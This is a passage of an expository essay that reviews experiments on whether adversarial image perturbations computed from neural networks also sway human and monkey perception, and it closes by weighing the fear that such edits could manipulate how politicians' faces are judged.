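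Some judgements keep improving well beyond 800 milliseconds of viewing. In a test described in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people had to tell AI-generated images from photographs. With one second to look, they did worse than chance on 43 per cent of the generated images. That fell to 30 per cent with five seconds, 25 with ten and 17 with twenty, and unlimited time brought no further gain. Those people were searching for flaws, such as a badly formed hand, which takes longer than naming an animal. But the study shows that a result which holds steady up to 800 milliseconds need not hold at ten seconds, and nobody seems to have tested Gaziv and colleagues' pictures for that long.

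Researchers still use time limits to make people more like feedforward networks, but the limits have become hard to defend on those grounds. In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (2025), 32 people compared three images shown together for 800 milliseconds, a limit the researchers chose to "mimic the feedforward processes" of the networks. That is nearly thirteen times as long as the 2018 display, and about four times as long as even slow feedback from the front of the brain takes to become prominent.

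## What the perturbations changed in the pictures, and why people may have followed them

The formula behind a perturbation gives a number for every pixel, but it doesn't show which changes a person would notice. Elsayed and colleagues looked through their altered photographs and described four apparent patterns.

Some perturbations broke up the edges of objects, especially with bands of medium width running across the outline. An outline is visible because one side is lighter than the other, and bands that alternately lighten and darken it break it into fragments. Other perturbations strengthened edges, either by raising the contrast or by creating a boundary between two textures. Some altered surface textures, and others exploited dark regions, where a small change in pixel value can look larger.

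The effect in dark regions comes partly from how screens work. On a typical screen, the light from a pixel grows roughly as its value to the power 2.2. The attack could raise a pixel's value by 32 levels, which about triples the light from a pixel that starts at 50 but adds only about 43 per cent to one that starts at 180.

The team's talk includes an example of each pattern. The examples appear to be a cabbage with its texture altered towards broccoli, a spider with its dark parts altered towards snake, another spider with its edges strengthened towards snake, and a snake with its edges broken towards spider. The last might work because a snake has one long unbroken contour, while a spider has a cluster of short ones.

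That is only a guess, and Elsayed and colleagues make clear that they ran no controlled experiment on how the perturbations worked. Their list would also fit almost any strong pattern laid over a photograph, which will weaken some edges, strengthen others and change the texture. The same pattern upside down does all of this too, yet it misled people less, so the effect must depend on which edges change and where. The researchers could have investigated this by confining the attack to outlines, or to dark areas, and comparing the results.

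### Whether the cat had partly become a dog

A perturbation that gives a spider snake-like edges may partly turn the picture into one of a snake, so someone who answers "snake" may be partly right. Elsayed and colleagues reply that people without a time limit still name the original animal in most of the pictures. They conclude that the perturbations did not change the true category and that people who saw the pictures briefly were fooled.

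At an ε of 32, this is right for most pictures but not all. In the later test without a time limit, people still named the wrong animal somewhat more often when the perturbation was the right way up. The perturbed cat also looks like a dog however long one studies it. The team explain that they picked this photograph because the cat already resembled a dog, and that no participant saw it. It can't have affected the results, but it shows what an attack of this strength can do to a suitable photograph.

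It is hard to say what would make such a picture "really" a dog. Elsayed and colleagues point out that an altered photograph no longer records a real scene. If the answer depended on what stood in front of the camera, a cat photograph painted over until it showed only a dog would still count as a cat. The team went by what careful viewers report, but by that standard careful viewers can never be wrong.

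Veerabadran and colleagues avoid this either-or choice by describing a perturbed picture as carrying a predominant signal, the original object, and a subordinate one, the perturbation. They ask whether the weaker signal also influences people. At the smallest ε they used, 2, there is little chance the picture has become an instance of the new category.

But the later experiments also changed the question that people answered. People who are asked which of two omelette pictures looks more cat-like can't make a mistake in the ordinary sense, because neither shows a cat. If one copy has slightly more cat-like edges, choosing it may even be correct. The later experiments remove most of the doubt about the category, but they no longer show that anyone was fooled.

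### Similar processing, similar experience, or a guess

A pattern computed from networks may push people in the same direction because networks and brains process pictures alike. Convolutional networks borrow an idea from the visual cortex, in which small local filters feed later stages that respond to larger and more complex shapes. A pattern that exploits this arrangement might work on both networks and brains.

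Or perhaps the structure of brains and neural networks matters little, and both have learned the same regularities from the same kind of scenes. A less interesting possibility is that people were guessing, and with only two buttons, a faint curve was enough to make them press "snake".

Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it sometimes errs on ordinary noise or natural variation. People do make such errors, so adversarial pictures should exist for them too. But the argument doesn't explain why the same pictures would mislead both people and networks.

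### Changing the network's wiring

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether a model's architecture matters by making perturbations with a convolutional model and a self-attention model. A self-attention network cuts the picture into patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. At each layer it computes how much weight each patch should give to every other patch, however far apart they are. Engineers developed the method for language and didn't model it on the visual system. The two models were trained on the same data and were about equally accurate on ImageNet, at 86.3 per cent for the convolutional model and 86.6 per cent for the self-attention model.

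Images made with the convolutional model and with the self-attention model both swayed people. In a version of the omelette task, people's choices matched the convolutional model's prediction on 51.5 per cent of trials and the self-attention model's on 52.5 per cent, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.062).

Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to a sensitivity that people and networks share to higher-order statistics of natural images. They conclude that a rough likeness between a network's structure and the brain's can't be the main reason people follow the perturbations. The simplest statistics describe single pixels, such as average brightness, or pairs of pixels, such as how often neighbours match. Higher-order statistics involve many pixels at once. For example, an edge in a photograph tends to continue smoothly, and fur tends to end at an animal's outline.

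The experiment is good evidence that local filters aren't necessary. It is weaker evidence for shared statistics, an explanation the team reached by elimination. Both models had stacked layers and had learned to name objects in the same photographs, so they may process pictures in similar ways despite their different wiring. A more direct test would keep the wiring and the task fixed and change the training photographs. If shared statistics are the explanation, a network trained on very unnatural pictures should produce perturbations that hardly affect people.

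The adversarially trained networks described earlier complicate both accounts. They had the same architecture as an ordinary ResNet, but their perturbations changed people's answers far more. The patterns a network learns to rely on seem to matter at least as much as its architecture.

### A preference for patterns with more edges

Veerabadran and colleagues then compared the two models directly. They used each model to perturb a copy of the same photograph towards the same category, at an ε of 16, and asked 396 people which copy looked more like that category. People chose the copy made with the self-attention model on roughly 60 to 63 per cent of trials.

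This preference is surprisingly large. In the earlier task, the leans for the two models were 2.5 and 1.5 points, so if both tasks measured the same effect, the direct comparison should have given a lean of about 1 point. The actual lean was more than ten times that. The large ε may account for some of the gap.

Another possible reason is that self-attention patterns look more like objects in general. In the omelette task, both copies came from the same model, so this effect would largely cancel out. It wouldn't in the direct comparison, where the copies came from different models. People there were asked only about the category that both copies had been made to suggest. If they had also preferred the self-attention copy when asked about an unrelated category, their preference would be weak evidence that it looked more like a cat or dog in particular.

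The self-attention perturbations looked more structured and tended to follow the edges in the photograph. The team measured this with a program that extracts the edges from a perturbation and adds up their strength. The self-attention perturbations had significantly greater total edge strength, while the two sets of pictures did not clearly differ in brightness or contrast. People also tended to prefer the copy with the stronger edges, but the rank correlation was only 0.16 (95 per cent interval 0.06 to 0.25), which accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in the rankings.

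This is the closest thing to a test of the patterns the 2018 team saw by eye. It suggests that edges play some part, but it used different pictures and networks, and nobody changed the edges alone to see the effect.

Another reason Veerabadran and colleagues offer for the preference is that their self-attention model is slightly more like people in how often it goes by shape. On the shape-against-texture test mentioned earlier, it went by shape 46.9 per cent of the time, compared with 41.7 per cent for their convolutional model. That difference is much smaller than the gap between either model and people, who went by shape 96 per cent of the time.

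### Guessing from surface features

Dujmović and colleagues are the main critics of the idea that people and networks interpret adversarial images alike. Most of their work concerns the synthetic pictures described earlier. They began by reanalysing Zhou and Firestone's experiments, in which nearly 90 per cent of participants seemed to agree with the network.

In the experiments behind that figure, each person saw 48 pictures and chose one of 48 labels for each, so someone guessing would match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted people as agreeing with the network if they matched it at least twice, and added half of those who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would count about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants as agreeing. On average, participants matched the network on about 10 per cent of pictures, compared with 2 per cent expected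 from guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half or more.

The remaining agreement varied between pictures. A few looked like their label, such as one labelled "chain-link fence". For many others, people seemed to rule out options by colour or shape, as they did with the "volcano" pattern. Dujmović and colleagues also generated pictures resembling television static, which two ImageNet networks labelled confidently. When people had to pick which of three pictures matched a given label, they did no better than chance, either overall or on any single picture.

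Dujmović and colleagues apply the same idea to the 2018 experiment. They note that people's accuracy fell by less than 10 per cent, while the networks misclassified the pictures with high confidence. They suggest that some perturbed pictures contain a few superficial features that people can use.

Not all of this criticism applies to the 2018 experiment. The complaint about counting participants doesn't, because the main results are averages over answers. The static pictures show that a network can be confident about something meaningless to people, but the 2018 attack had to start from a photograph and mislead ten networks at once. The choice of pictures is also less of a concern, because the 2018 team selected them by the networks' answers, not by how convincing they looked.

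The point about answer options does apply, most of all to the false condition.

Guessing explains less when one of the two answers is right. A perturbed cat still has fur, ears and whiskers, so a sensible guess from surface features would usually be "cat". People may well have guessed, but for the guess to become "dog", the perturbation must have added something dog-like or hidden something cat-like. The criticism does undermine the stronger reading that people saw a dog.

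A result from the later project supports the critics. Elsayed (2021), in *Adversarial examples for humans*, describes an early version of the paired task, with about 100 participants in each experiment. When one copy was perturbed towards cat and the other towards dog, people choosing the more cat-like copy agreed with the networks only slightly and not reliably. When the second copy instead had the cat perturbation flipped, the agreement was clear even at an ε of 2. Elsayed suggested that cat and dog perturbations might share features because cats and dogs are both animals.

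In the published version of the cat-against-dog test, every pair consists of an animal and an object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. People could have favoured the targeted class by noticing something faintly animal-like, without any impression of a cat in particular. The 2018 false condition is better evidence on this point, since people there did favour whichever of cat and dog the perturbation targeted, though with an ε of 40. The effect was also clear in their quickest answers, when they had less time to reason about which button fit best.

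### What happens in the brain

Button presses can't show where in the visual system a perturbation takes effect. Veerabadran and colleagues mention a brain-imaging study by Han and colleagues, which found that the early visual cortex represents adversarial perturbations differently from random noise. The brain must register this difference for it to affect behaviour, but that alone may not be enough.

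In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, but Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) approached the question through models of the brain. They used existing scans of four people who had looked at the same 1,000 photographs, and focused on regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. They took 14 standard networks and several adversarially trained ones, and for each found the weighted sum of one layer's outputs that best predicted the brain's response. The networks predicted the response about equally well.

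They then searched for faint changes to a photograph that would move the prediction as far as possible:

s = max | g(f(x)) − g(f(x + δ)) |, over all changes δ up to a fixed size.

Here x is the photograph, f gives the outputs of the network's layer, and g is the weighted sum that turns them into a predicted brain response. A large s means the prediction is fragile.

Changes too faint for people to notice greatly shifted the standard networks' predictions. In one example, the predicted response to a face that should have strongly excited the face region fell well outside the expected range. A change that worked on one standard network had little effect on the others. The adversarially trained networks' predictions shifted much less, and changes computed from those networks carried over better to others. When McNeal and Ratan Murty made these changes large enough to have a comparable effect,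 the pictures changed in ways that made sense, such as becoming more or less face-like.

So two networks can predict the brain's response to ordinary photographs equally well and still disagree about which small changes matter. This weakens one of the original reasons for expecting perturbations to affect people, that activity in networks' deep layers predicts activity in primate brains. It also fits the idea that standard networks have many quirks that other networks don't share, which an attack on ten of them would partly filter out. But the people scanned did not see any perturbed pictures. McNeal and Ratan Murty present their altered images as predictions for future experiments, and their findings so far are about models of the brain.

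Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) provide direct evidence from monkeys in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that handles object recognition. On the first day they measured responses to ordinary photographs, typically at ten recording sites. Overnight they fitted a network to those responses and used it to compute perturbations meant to raise activity at chosen sites, or in a chosen combination of them. The next day they showed the monkeys the perturbed images.

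The perturbations were nearly invisible but had the intended effect. At one site, ordinary photographs produced between 54 and 294 spikes per second, while the perturbed versions averaged 514. Unintended changes at the other sites were much smaller. The effects were smaller and less precise than the network predicted.

This result comes from recorded brain activity rather than choices between two buttons, so educated guessing can't explain it. At least one network shares enough with the primate visual system to predict how small, computed changes to an image will affect activity there. The 2018 attack was harder, however, because it used no recordings from the brains it was meant to influence. The monkeys also didn't name what they saw, and extra activity at a few recording sites isn't the same as seeing a dog.

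Gaziv and colleagues looked for a single fixed pattern that they could add to any photograph, but the network predicted that it would have no net effect on the neurons, so the pattern had to be computed for each photograph. The upside-down controls suggest that this is also true for people.

### Photographs of politicians

The 2018 team warned that altering a politician's photograph to make the face look more or less trustworthy might affect an election. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the concern more cautiously. They write that their results suggest an attack might make a politician look more cat-like or dog-like, but that whether it could change an impression such as trustworthiness remains an open question.

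They worry mainly about scale. A computer can produce such perturbations automatically and aim them at a chosen effect, and viewers may take them for noise. An influence too weak to notice in one person could still be reliable across a population. Sohl-Dickstein worries more about AI systems generating video, sound and text to manipulate a particular person, and treats the experiments as an early example of this.

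The choice between cat and dog supports only a small part of the idea that perturbations could make a face look more trustworthy. ImageNet has thousands of pictures labelled as cats and dogs but no label for trustworthiness, so an attacker would need a network trained to predict how people judge faces, and its perturbations would also have to work on people. This is plausible, because if people respond to altered edges and textures, a slight change around the mouth or eyebrows might well affect how a face comes across. Portrait retouchers already make such changes by hand, and a computer would now find them instead.

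The other difficulty is the size of the effect. With an ε of 2, people's choices moved from 50 to about 52 per cent, in a task designed so that nothing else could guide them. If a perturbation moved undecided voters by as much, it could matter in a close election, but most voters have other reasons for their choice. By the formula used earlier for two-way choices, the same influence would move someone who is 90 per cent likely to vote for a candidate by about 0.7 points, and someone who is 99 per cent likely by less than 0.1. Even these figures hold only if a slight change in how a face looks carries over in full to a vote days or weeks later, and the experiments measured only the next button press.
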